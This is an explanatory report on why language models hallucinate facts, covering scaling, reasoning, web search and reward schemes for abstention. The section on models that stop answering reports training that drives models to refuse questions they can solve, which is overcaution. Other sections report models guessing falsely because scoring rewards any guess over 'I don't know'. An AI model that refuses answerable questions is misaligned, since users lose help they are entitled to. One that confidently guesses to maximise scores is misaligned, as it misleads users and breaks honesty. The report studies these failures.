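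The experiment is two years old and used artificial text, so the factor of ten may not apply to current models. But it does show that scaling can remove errors on facts in the training data, though this takes a lot of resources. Li cites another estimate from 2024, by Lu and colleagues, that memorising all the facts in the public database Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters and a hundred passes through the data. Several current models are that large, but Wikidata covers only a small part of what people ask about.

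### Knowledge and guessing change separately

These experiments measure what a model knows. The number of false statements also depends on whether the model abstains when it doesn't know the answer, which is why the AA-Omniscience test counts wrong answers and abstentions separately. When Jackson and colleagues published its first results in November 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 shared the highest accuracy, 39%. Their hallucination rates, the share of the remaining 61% of questions that they answered wrongly, were 64% for Grok 4 and 81% for GPT-5. Grok 4 therefore gave wrong answers to about 39% of all questions and GPT-5 to about 49%.

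Of the 36 models in the original test, only three gave more correct answers than wrong ones. A program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have ranked fourth on the net score (correct answers minus wrong ones). Claude 4.1 Opus ranked first because it guessed less often, although it answered slightly fewer questions correctly than Grok 4 and GPT-5.

Among open-weight models, accuracy clearly increased with size, as in the studies of recall, but the hallucination rate did not consistently fall. For example, Jackson and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 405B had a higher net score than larger versions of Kimi K2 because its hallucination rate was only 51%. NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano, with 9 billion parameters, also outscored some larger models.

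By December 2026 the best accuracy had doubled. The table shows how this affected false answers. The share of all questions answered wrongly is calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Test | Accuracy | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | November 2025 | 16% | 22% | 26% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | November 2025 | 36% | 31% | about 49% |
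| Grok 4 | November 2025 | 39% | 39% | 64% |
| GPT-5 (high) | November 2025 | 39% | 49% | 81% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 79% | about 12% | about 57% |

On the current results page of Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.2 has an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The net score is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, so the model must have answered about 12% of the questions wrong. Dividing this by the 21% it didn't get right gives a hallucination rate of about 57%. Because the published scores are rounded, the true rate could be between 51% and 63%.

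The two sets of results come from different versions of the test, so their scores are not directly comparable. For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis cut the test from 6,000 questions to 3,000. It removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, and added new ones. Most models score lower on the new version, so the change of questions can't account for the higher accuracy and probably hides part of the improvement.

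A user who asks Claude Fable 5.2 one of these difficult questions is therefore much less likely to get a false answer than a GPT-5 user was a year earlier. Most of that improvement comes from answering more questions correctly. When Fable can't answer correctly, it still guesses more than half the time, more often than Claude 4.1 Opus did on the older, easier set.

Other models behave very differently on such questions. Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 4%, so it can't be wrong on more than about 4% of all questions, whatever its accuracy. Its net score is lower than Fable's, so it must answer fewer questions correctly. LFM3-1.7B has a rate of 8%, so it must abstain on nearly everything it doesn't know. It also gives fewer false answers than Fable, although a model that small can store few of the facts in the test.

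A model's knowledge and its tendency to guess can thus vary separately, so a large model can guess often and a small one rarely. The results don't show how much of the rise in accuracy came from larger networks, because most leading developers keep their models' sizes secret. Li's results for open-weight models suggest that size mattered, since newer models had no more knowledge than older ones with the same number of parameters.

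### Errors within long answers

Each question in AA-Omniscience requires only a short answer, but people often ask chatbots for a biography or an explanation with dozens of claims. Chakrabarti (2026) argues in *Reliability Scales Inversely* that bigger models are less reliable in such answers. In the study, 11 open-weight models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters wrote long answers to three sets of prompts, including one about subjects from real chatbot conversations. Chakrabarti checked the individual claims in each answer and estimated the share that were unsupported at the beginning of an answer and the relative increase in that share by the end.

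On LongFact++, one of the three sets of prompts, larger Qwen3 models started their answers with error rates up to seven times lower than those of smaller models. However, the relative rise in the error rate within an answer was up to 39 times as large in the larger models. The error rate at the end of an answer is the initial rate multiplied by this relative rise.

| Parameters | Unsupported claims at the start | Relative rise | Unsupported claims at the end | Supported claims overall |
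|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 63.0% | 13.9% | 72% | 37.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 38.3% | 48.5% | 57% | 51.7% |
| 4 billion | 26.5% | 86.6% | 49% | 59.3% |
| 8 billion | 21.2% | 96.6% | 42% | 65.0% |
| 14 billion | 18.7% | 82.1% | 34% | 68.7% |
| 32 billion | 11.1% | 152.8% | 28% | 75.2% |

The largest model's error rate grows by the biggest factor over the course of an answer, but it is still the lowest at the end. It rises by 17 percentage points, compared with 23 for the model with 4 billion parameters. These results support the claim that bigger models are less reliable only if "reliable" means staying close to the initial error rate, however high that was.

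The factor of 39 comes from FActScore, another of the three sets. There, the error rate within an answer rose by 5.8% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and by 229.6% for the 32-billion-parameter model. But the smaller model started with 90.1% of its claims unsupported, so its error rate could have risen by at most 11% before reaching 100%.

Some of the effect remains after allowing for this ceiling, for instance by comparing odds (the number of unsupported claims for each supported one). On LongFact++, these odds rise by a factor of 1.5 within an answer from the smallest Qwen3 model and by a factor of 3.1 within one from the largest. The overall share of supported claims rose with every step up in size in all three families, with two exceptions. Between 14 billion and 32 billion parameters, it fell slightly on FActScore, from 67.2% to 65.1%, and on the prompts from real conversations, from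 42.3% to 37.1%.

Chakrabarti also examined whether one unsupported claim leads to another. In the smallest Qwen3 model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported if it followed an unsupported claim rather than a supported one. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the ratio was 1.71. But the error rate after a supported claim was 74% in the smallest model and only 29% in the larger one. Multiplying each rate by its ratio gives an error rate after an unsupported claim of about 80% in the smallest model and 50% in the larger one. An unsupported claim therefore predicts another more strongly in the larger model, but the next claim is still more likely to be supported than in the smallest model.

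These ratios also contradict the assumption in LeCun's formula that errors are independent. Errors cluster partly because some subjects are harder than others, but they still clustered when Chakrabarti looked only at answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims. The likely reason is that the model treats its earlier text as given. If it has put a scientist at the wrong university, it may then name colleagues and prizes that fit the mistake.

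To test the mechanism, Chakrabarti ran a stronger model alongside the one writing the answer. Where the two diverged sharply, the procedure lowered the probability of tokens on which their disagreement was unusually far from its average, while keeping that average fixed. This removed 35% to 74% of the later unsupported claims in the six models tested. The result suggests that some of these errors come from how a model picks among possible continuations, not only from a general lack of knowledge. But the correction depends on information from a stronger model, so it isn't an effect of scale alone, and developers of the strongest model have no stronger one to use.

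### Which weaknesses have disappeared

Models change quickly, so older measurements may no longer describe current ones. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated 50 widely cited experiments on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They fitted a trend to each result and compared the trend's value in September 2026 with the original effect. They classified a finding as expired if a fifth or less of the effect remained.

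By this standard, 44% of the findings had expired, 34% had weakened, 16% had persisted at roughly their original strength, and 6% had become stronger. The expired findings included failures to count letters and to find facts in the middle of long documents.

Some newer models had also nearly stopped inventing references. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews, and 55% of the works it cited did not exist. Queen and Zou gave the same prompts to newer models and found that GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented references, though some other models still invented them.

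The scores from Smith and colleagues support this finding. Claude Opus 4.6 scored only 0.81 for overall quality in their test, but 0.92 for authenticity. Most of its shortfall in quality came from references that were real but not fully relevant. Kalai and Vempala's suspicion about references therefore looks plausible.

Hallucinations about specialised subjects have been more persistent. Queen and Zou classify both these and invented software package names as weakened but not expired. This fits the evidence that recall errors disappear first on well-documented subjects and decline slowly on obscure ones.

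Invented references have nearly disappeared, which shows that a common form of hallucination can become rare. But Queen and Zou track release dates rather than size, so we can't tell from their results how much of the change is due to scale.

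## Can longer reasoning or web search supply the missing facts?

A developer can also give a model more computing time per answer without changing its weights. A reasoning model uses this time to try out approaches and check steps in a long intermediate text. Alternatively, a program can ask a model the same question many times and choose the most common answer. Both methods have worked well in mathematics, where a model can derive the answer from the question. It is less clear that they help with a fact the model never learned, such as a person's birthday.

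### Reasoning models and factual errors

In April 2025 OpenAI published a system card, a report on safety and performance, for its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. On PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures, o3 hallucinated on 33% of questions and o4-mini on 48%, compared with 16% for the older reasoning model o1. OpenAI said this was because o3 made more claims overall, both right and wrong, and o4-mini, a smaller model, knew less.

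Chinese-language tests gave similar results. HKU Business School's *Beware AI's Tall Tales* evaluated 37 Chinese and American models. On its scale for factual questions, where higher is better, the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini scored 49 and 44. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which do not write out their reasoning before answering, scored 53 and 59.

Later reasoning models reversed the pattern. GPT-5 scored 72 on the same scale in its reasoning mode. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, which shows hallucination rates as low as about 1% on LongFact, a test of long answers on well-documented topics, even without web search. On AssistantBench, a test that requires web searches, GPT-5 guessed less often than o3 and more of its answers were right, according to *Latest updates and insights from the HAL community on Twitter* (Peter Kirgis, 2025).

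None of these comparisons isolates the effect of reasoning, because the models also differ in other ways. A cleaner experiment keeps the model fixed and varies only how long it reasons.

In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested whether longer reasoning helps 14 models answer factual questions without web access. They used 800 questions from SimpleQA, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and 824 from FRAMES, which often require combining several facts, such as which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Pablo Picasso died. To lengthen the reasoning, they raised the reasoning effort setting or token budget in models that had one. For the others, they added the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop reasoning.

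The prompt told most models to answer only if they were sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". With this instruction, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 abstained on more than 80% of the questions, so the researchers left it out for those two.

For most models, longer reasoning hardly changed accuracy. o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, but its accuracy stayed almost the same. On FRAMES, GPT-5 gained a few percentage points between low and medium effort and nothing more at high effort. The main exceptions were Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which gained 18 and 28 points on FRAMES. With the smallest budget, 256 tokens, both often ran out before they finished reasoning.

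The share of all questions answered wrongly changed more than accuracy did, and it often increased. Zhao and colleagues found that when a model gave a false answer at only one of the two reasoning lengths, in most cases it had abstained at the other. The table shows four models' results on SimpleQA.

| Model | Change in wrong answers with longer reasoning | Share of new or removed false answers that involved an abstention |
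|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | +25 points | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +10 points | 77% |
| Grok-3 mini | −4 points | 93% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | −12 points | 89% |

When Grok-3 mini stopped giving a false answer, it usually said "I don't know" instead and seldom found the right answer. Nearly all of gpt-oss-20b's new false answers were to questions on which it had abstained at low effort.

The reasoning texts of gpt-oss-20b suggest how this happens. In one case, the model had to say when the computer scientist John Mylopoulos received an honour from the AI association AAAI. At low effort, it considered a few possibilities and abstained. At high effort, it wrote "maybe in 2005", described a list of that year's fellows that supposedly included him, though it had no access to such a list, and ended up "fairly sure" of the wrong year. The early guess shaped the rest of the reasoning, as early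 errors do in long answers. On SimpleQA, the eventual wrong answer first appeared 46% of the way through the reasoning text at low effort and 17% at high effort.

Longer reasoning can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) compares Qwen3 models' answers to trivia questions from TriviaQA with and without reasoning. The models answered some questions correctly without reasoning but incorrectly with it. Each model used the same network in both modes, so it had stored enough to answer these questions correctly, and the reasoning led it to a wrong answer.

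Asking the same question repeatedly and taking a majority vote worked better. Zhao and colleagues sampled up to 15 answers per question from several models. Voting reduced false answers in every model they tried but did not consistently raise accuracy. Most of the improvement again came from abstentions. When voting removed a false answer from o3-mini, it replaced it with an abstention in 80% of cases and with the correct answer in 20%. Abstentions probably win the vote because wrong guesses are spread over many names and dates, while all abstentions count as the same answer.

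### Why extra computing can't add an arbitrary fact

Zhao and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. Like Kalai and colleagues, they consider arbitrary facts, which nobody can infer from other facts. Suppose that each person's birthday is a random draw from 365 dates. The argument then has three steps:

1. The birthday can influence the model only through training. If it is missing from the training text, the weights contain no information about it.
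2. The model produces its reasoning text from the weights, the question and random choices between tokens. The question and the random choices contain no information about the birthday either.
3. The final answer depends only on the question and the reasoning text.

Information theory measures how much one thing reveals about another as mutual information, written I. According to a theorem called the data-processing inequality, a step that works only on the output of the previous step can lose information about the original fact but can't add any. Therefore:

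I(A; R | c) ≤ I(A; T | c) ≤ I(A; p | c)

Here A is the correct answer, R the model's final answer, T everything it generates before that answer, p the trained model and c the question. The final answer can't contain more information about the birthday than the weights do. The same is true of a majority vote over many samples, since they all come from the same weights.

A second theorem, Fano's inequality, turns this into a minimum error rate. If there are m equally likely answers and information is measured in bits, then:

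probability of not giving the correct answer ≥ 1 − (I(A; p | c) + 1) / log₂ m

Specifying a birthday takes log₂ 365, or about 8.5, bits. If the weights contain no information about the date, the formula gives a minimum failure rate of 88%. This bound is loose, since a random guess fails 99.7% of the time. If the weights contain 4 bits of information about the date, the minimum falls to about 41%. The minimum does not depend on the length of the reasoning text.

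The formula counts "I don't know" as a failure, so it limits accuracy, not the number of true or false statements a model makes. A model can still use extra computing to detect that it has no information about a birthday. If a program repeats the question and the model gives a different date each time, the model can abstain.

The argument still allows reasoning to help with factual questions, and Zhao and colleagues don't claim otherwise. The information in the weights sets the limit, but a short answer may not use all of it. Even if few training documents mention Picasso's death and Pink Floyd together, a model that has stored 1973 as the year of both his death and *The Dark Side of the Moon* can combine the two facts. Reasoning may also help a model retrieve a fact it stores only weakly. Writing down a scientist's field, university and co-authors gives the model more context, which may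 raise the probability of the right name. It can also raise the probability of a wrong one, as with Mylopoulos.

Reasoning can expose contradictions as well. If an answer has someone graduating before they were born, at least one of the dates must be wrong. The contradiction is a good reason to withhold the answer, although it doesn't reveal the right date.

### What web search adds

The data-processing argument doesn't apply to a model that can search the web. The model writes a query, a search engine returns pages, and a program adds text from those pages to the prompt. If that text includes the birthday, the model doesn't need to have stored it.

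Reasoning combined with web search works very well on short questions with one clear answer. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5, using its reasoning mode and web search, reaches 95.1% accuracy on SimpleQA. About 3% of the test's reference answers are probably faulty, so there is little room for improvement.

Google's FACTS test has one part that models answer from memory and another in which they can search. According to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, GPT-5 scored 55.8% from memory and 77.7% with search, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 30.6% and 73.2%. The two parts use different questions, so the score differences only roughly measure what search contributes, but Claude nearly caught up with GPT-5 when both could search.

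### HalluHard and the checking of citations

Fan and colleagues designed HalluHard to be difficult even with search. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Half of the questions on research come from papers with more than 1,000 citations and half from papers with 5 to 30. A second language model reads each answer and writes a follow-up question, so every conversation has three rounds. The prompt includes an instruction to cite a source for each factual claim.

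An automated judge then extracts individual claims from the answers and searches for the cited sources. It can read full texts, including PDFs, whereas an earlier method relied on the short excerpts in search results. For each claim, the judge checks whether the source exists as cited and whether it supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination. For programming, the judge looks for invented packages, imports and functions, and if it finds even one, the whole response counts as a hallucination.

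HalluHard's hallucination rate is the share of checked claims, or of programming responses, that fail. It can count true statements with bad citations as hallucinations, so its figures are not comparable with those from AA-Omniscience or SimpleQA.

| Field | GPT-5.2, reasoning | GPT-5.2, reasoning and search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
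| Research | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Web search halved Claude Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate and cut GPT-5.2's by almost a third. But with search, GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on legal cases and Opus did slightly worse on programming. Developers have released several generations of models since this test, so current rates may be much lower.

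The results for research questions show that a model can easily avoid citing a nonexistent source if it has just opened a real one through search. Reporting correctly what the source contains is harder.

| Model | Source missing or wrongly cited | Claim not supported by the source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning and search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
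| Claude Opus 4.5, search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

In one example, a model cited the SimpleQA paper for the claim that the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper exists and the citation was correct, but the test's questions must have answers that do not change over time. A user who only checked that the paper was real would have missed the mistake.

Fan and colleagues also measured the effect of reasoning on these longer answers. On legal questions without search, GPT-5.2 had a hallucination rate of 46.4% with reasoning switched off and 28.8% at low effort. More effort made little consistent difference, with rates of 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Claude Opus 4.5 stayed at about 45% at every setting. DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better than its ordinary chat model, averaging 76.8% across the four fields compared with 75.8% for the chat model. Turning reasoning on can thus reduce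 unsupported claims in some models, but longer reasoning also tends to produce longer answers, with more claims that can be wrong.

Later in the conversation, models also repeated between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from their first answers. In programming, hallucinations became less common in later rounds, probably because the follow-up questions were narrower.

### Why search does not settle the matter

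Checking every claim takes a lot of work. HalluHard's judge runs up to five rounds of searching per claim. The answers that Fan and colleagues used to compare judges contained about 12 claims each, so checking one answer can take about 60 searches. The searches cost only about 11 cents for ten answers, but a language model also has to plan them and read the results. Two postgraduate students needed around ten hours to check just over 120 claims from ten answers, or about five minutes per claim. A chatbot that has to reply within seconds can't check as thoroughly, but developers can run slower checks during training and use the results as a reward.

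HalluHard's judge also makes mistakes. In 87.9% of cases, it agreed with the students on whether a source supported a claim, while the students agreed with each other in 92.5%. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, and the models made some errors because they couldn't open PDFs from the links they found, a problem better software can fix.

A model can also read a page correctly and still apply it to the wrong question. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and analysed their answers to 22 of the questions. Many answers were reliable, but chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, and several gave rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. To avoid such errors, a model that finds an official page must also check the date and place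 the page applies to.

Some questions have no published answer. A web search can't find what a private person had for lunch last Tuesday if nobody wrote it down. It may still return pages about people with the same name, and the model then has to detect that none of those pages contains the answer.

Models may find it harder to abstain when they have a little information than when they have none. In a separate experiment with short questions, Fan and colleagues asked models about little-known artworks and papers and about invented ones. The models abstained less often and guessed more often on the real ones. HalluHard's *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard* calls this a "dangerous middle zone", in which traces of a subject in the training data make a question seem answerable and the model fills in the missing details with likely ones. A few loosely related search results could have the same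 effect.

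## Why do models guess when they could say they do not know?

A model that has little information about a subject could say that it does not know. OpenAI's guidelines for its models rank a correct answer above abstaining, and abstaining above a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess anyway because developers select them by test scores that give no credit for abstaining. Reinforcement learning can strengthen this tendency, because it often uses the same kind of score as a reward.

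### The arithmetic of a guess

Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. Under this rule, any guess with a chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues prove that such a guess always exists if the list of possible answers is finite and at least one of them is correct, because the chances the model assigns to the answers must then add up to at least 1 and can't all be zero. OpenAI points out that over thousands of questions, a model that guesses blindly, even at birthdays, scores higher than one that admits it doesn't know.

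A penalty for errors changes this. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. If the model has a probability q of being right, then:

expected score of answering = q − L(1 − q)

This is above zero only if q is greater than L/(1 + L), a threshold that goes back to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. For a model that is 60% sure of its answer, the best choice depends on the penalty:

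| Penalty L | Confidence needed | Expected score of answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 0% | 0.6 | answer |
| 1 | above 50% | 0.2 | answer |
| 3 | above 75% | −0.6 | abstain |
| 9 | above 90% | −3.0 | abstain |

Few influential tests have such a penalty. Kalai and colleagues examined ten tests from popular leaderboards and found that nine give practically no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 points to a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem, but 5 or 6 to a fair reply with some factual errors or hallucinations.

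Accuracy can therefore be a misleading measure of what a model knows. On SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% of the questions right and 20.8% wrong, while the older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. When Kalai and colleagues told both models to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%, and its error rate rose to 76.7%. GPT-5-mini had scored lower at first only because it abstained more often.

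### Putting the scoring rule in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubrics", which state the scoring rule in the question itself. They tested the idea on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, to see whether a developer who looks only at the score would adopt a simple method for reducing hallucinations. In this method, the model answers a question twice and judges whether its answers agree. If they do, the program returns the first answer, and otherwise it abstains.

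They first ran the test without stating any rule. The shares of wrong answers below follow from the published scores.

| Model | Right | Right, with check | Wrong | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed many more wrong answers than right ones, but it lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who selects for accuracy would reject it.

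They then added a sentence to each question that stated the credit for abstaining. With the rule stated, the check raised the scores of all four models at every penalty. Grok 4's score rose from 0.22 to 0.26 at L = 1, and from 0.49 to 0.51 with no penalty. With no penalty, the prompt told the model never to abstain, so the check raised the score by picking the better of the two answers, without withholding any.

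The check would also have improved the score under a penalty that the model didn't know about. Without a stated rule, Grok 4 scores 0.02 at L = 1, and the check raises this to 0.21. Stating the rule without the check raised the score from 0.02 to 0.22. Stating the rule also lets the same model guess in a quiz and hold back elsewhere.

The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores without the check, so a program that always abstained would have scored higher. Some newer models are probably more cautious, given Gemini 4 Carbon's low hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience.

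### How reinforcement learning removes refusals

Rewards in reinforcement learning change a model's weights directly, unlike test scores, which influence which model a developer releases. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else affects refusals. They trained four small open-weight models on about 40,000 competition maths problems, then gave them unanswerable questions.

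In one of the original problems, someone erases a number from a list of consecutive whole numbers starting with 1. The remaining numbers average 35 7/17, and the task is to find the erased number, which is 7. Without the words "starting with 1", many answers fit. Given that version, a model with standard training assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

All four models refused less often after this training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for instance, refused 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. The training never rewarded "I don't know", so it did nothing to preserve that response.

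As a remedy, Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and used this reward:

- 1 for a correct answer to an answerable problem
- 1 for "I don't know" in reply to an unanswerable problem
- 0 for anything else

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then refused 85% of the unanswerable word problems. It also refused 99% of a set of unanswerable questions outside mathematics, such as where all aliens are located, compared with 9% after standard training. Its accuracy fell from 90% to 85% on primary-school problems and from 57% to 50% on a small set of competition problems. Larger shares of unanswerable problems in training reduced accuracy more. When they made up half of the training set, the accuracy of the base version of Qwen2.5-7B fell from about 55% to 45%.

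The results show that rewards quickly change how often the model refuses, but a question that has no answer is different from one whose answer the model doesn't know. Careful reading can reveal that a problem is missing a condition, but not whether the model has stored a particular birthday. The reward also still favours guessing on answerable problems, because "I don't know" earns zero, the same as a wrong answer. All the answerable test problems were mathematical, so the results don't show whether the model also began to refuse factual questions it could have answered.

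### Rewarding an honest probability

A model can also give an answer together with a probability that it is right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train models to do this with the reward:

reward = c − (s − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and s is the model's stated confidence, between 0 and 1. The squared term, known as the Brier score, penalises both confident errors and correct answers given with little confidence.

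Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the model states 100% confidence, the expected penalty is 0.4 and the expected reward is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If it states 60%, the expected penalty falls to 0.24 and the expected reward rises to 0.36, the highest possible with this answer. In general, if an answer has probability p of being right and the model states that probability as its confidence, the expected reward is p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true confidence in it.

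The logarithmic score, a common alternative to the Brier score, also rewards honest probabilities, but its penalties can be so large that a deliberately wrong answer earns a higher reward. A model with a 50% chance of being right that states 50% confidence has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19. If it instead gives an answer certain to be wrong and states 0% confidence, it gets 0. With the Brier score, a model that honestly states its probability p of being right has an expected reward of p², which is never below zero, so it gains nothing by giving a deliberately wrong answer.

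Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that came with a set of paragraphs, sometimes with the relevant ones removed. The new reward left accuracy almost unchanged, at 62.1% compared with 63.0% for ordinary right-or-wrong rewards, but it cut the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy from 37 percentage points to 3. On six other sets of questions, the gap fell from 46 points to 21, which is still large. The model also sometimes expressed high confidence in several contradictory answers to the same question.

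### Rewarding abstention

A model trained in this way still answers every question. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, reward the decision to abstain directly:

- +1 for a correct answer
- 0 for an abstention
- −1 for a wrong answer

The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several replies to the same question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If a group consists of a wrong answer and an abstention, right-or-wrong grading gives both the same reward, so training favours neither. With separate rewards for correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers, the abstention scores above the group's average and becomes more likely. If the group instead consists of a correct answer and an abstention, the abstention scores below average and becomes less likely.

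The table shows average results on four sets of factual questions, answered without retrieved documents. The abstention shares can be calculated from the other two columns.

| Model and training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, before training | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
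| Right-or-wrong reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| Three-way reward | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

With the three-way reward, Llama's false answers fell by more than half while its accuracy barely changed, so the improvement can't be due to new knowledge. But right-or-wrong training raised accuracy, and compared with models trained that way, Llama gave about a sixth fewer correct answers under the three-way reward and Qwen about a third fewer.

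The reward for abstaining controls this trade-off. In theory, rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 should make a model answer when it is more than 25%, 50% or 75% sure. In an experiment with retrieved documents, Llama abstained on 15%, 24% and 34% of questions at these rewards, and its share of wrong answers fell from 27% to 19% to 16%.

### Choosing the threshold when asking

A fixed reward trains a model to use a single confidence threshold for answering, although errors do more harm on some questions than on others. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) trained one model to follow a target stated in the prompt, such as "at least 90% of the answers you give should be right". For a target p, the penalty for an error is p/(1 − p), which sets the threshold at exactly p.

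In an earlier attempt with this reward, the model abstained equally often whatever the target. He and colleagues trace this failure to GRPO, which divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation. In a group of four wrong answers and four abstentions, the rewards are −1 and 0 with a penalty of 1, and −9 and 0 with a penalty of 9. After GRPO subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, the values are −1 and +1 in both cases, so the size of the penalty has no effect. Most groups in training contained only one or two kinds of outcome, so the model learned almost nothing about the target.

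He and colleagues left out the division. Penalties at very high targets then became large enough to dominate training, so the researchers gradually scaled down all the rewards for those targets, which leaves the threshold unchanged. With a 4-billion-parameter model, raising the target from 10% to 90% raised the abstention rate from about 19% to 49%, averaged over eight tests. The accuracy of the answers it gave rose from about 68% to 81%, still well short of 90%, so the model responds to the target but doesn't reliably meet it.

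Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely specify how confident a model must be before it answers. A company that runs a medical chatbot could set that threshold for them, but a general assistant may get a trivia question and a dosage question in the same conversation. The assistant would have to infer the stakes from each question, and testing that ability requires someone to judge how much harm each error would do.

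### Models that stop answering

Penalties can also make a model too cautious. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows how training can push a model towards refusing everything. If answering every question would lose points on average, training lowers the model's general tendency to answer. Because the model uses the same parameters for many questions, it also becomes less likely to answer those it can solve.

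The drift is hard to reverse because each training update is proportional to a(1 − a), where a is the probability of answering. This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.01 when it answers once in a hundred. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, but its effect shrinks by the same factor. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from a negative number towards zero, so the training curve appears to show improvement.

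Che and colleagues prove this only for simplified models, not for ordinary language models. In their experiments, however, it took at most ten training steps for language models to stop answering questions they could still solve. The models of Wei and colleagues and of He and colleagues kept answering under similar rewards, so collapse is a risk but not certain. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which studies models that search the web, tries to prevent collapse by adjusting the reward for abstaining during training. The reward is higher for difficult questions and includes a penalty against collapse.

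Che and colleagues prefer to remove abstention from training. They train the model to always answer and state its confidence, using a reward much like Damani and colleagues'. A program then withholds answers whose confidence falls below a chosen threshold, which can be changed without retraining the model.

### Can a model tell which of its answers are wrong?

All of these methods rely on some internal sign of ignorance, and that sign has to separate right answers from wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) points out that a calibrated model can fail to do this if it is 60% sure of every answer. The ability to separate them is called discrimination. Researchers often measure it as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than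 chance, and 1 is perfect.

For factual questions, Yona and colleagues find that published scores for how well models distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones are mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model that scores 0.71 and answers 75 of 100 questions correctly. To cut its error rate from 25% to 5%, the model has to withhold 52% of its correct answers, which leaves 36. With a score of 0.85 it would lose about 28% of them, and the loss becomes negligible only at about 0.95. They conjecture that models may never make this distinction perfectly, and that developers accept hallucinations because they don't want to lose so many correct answers.

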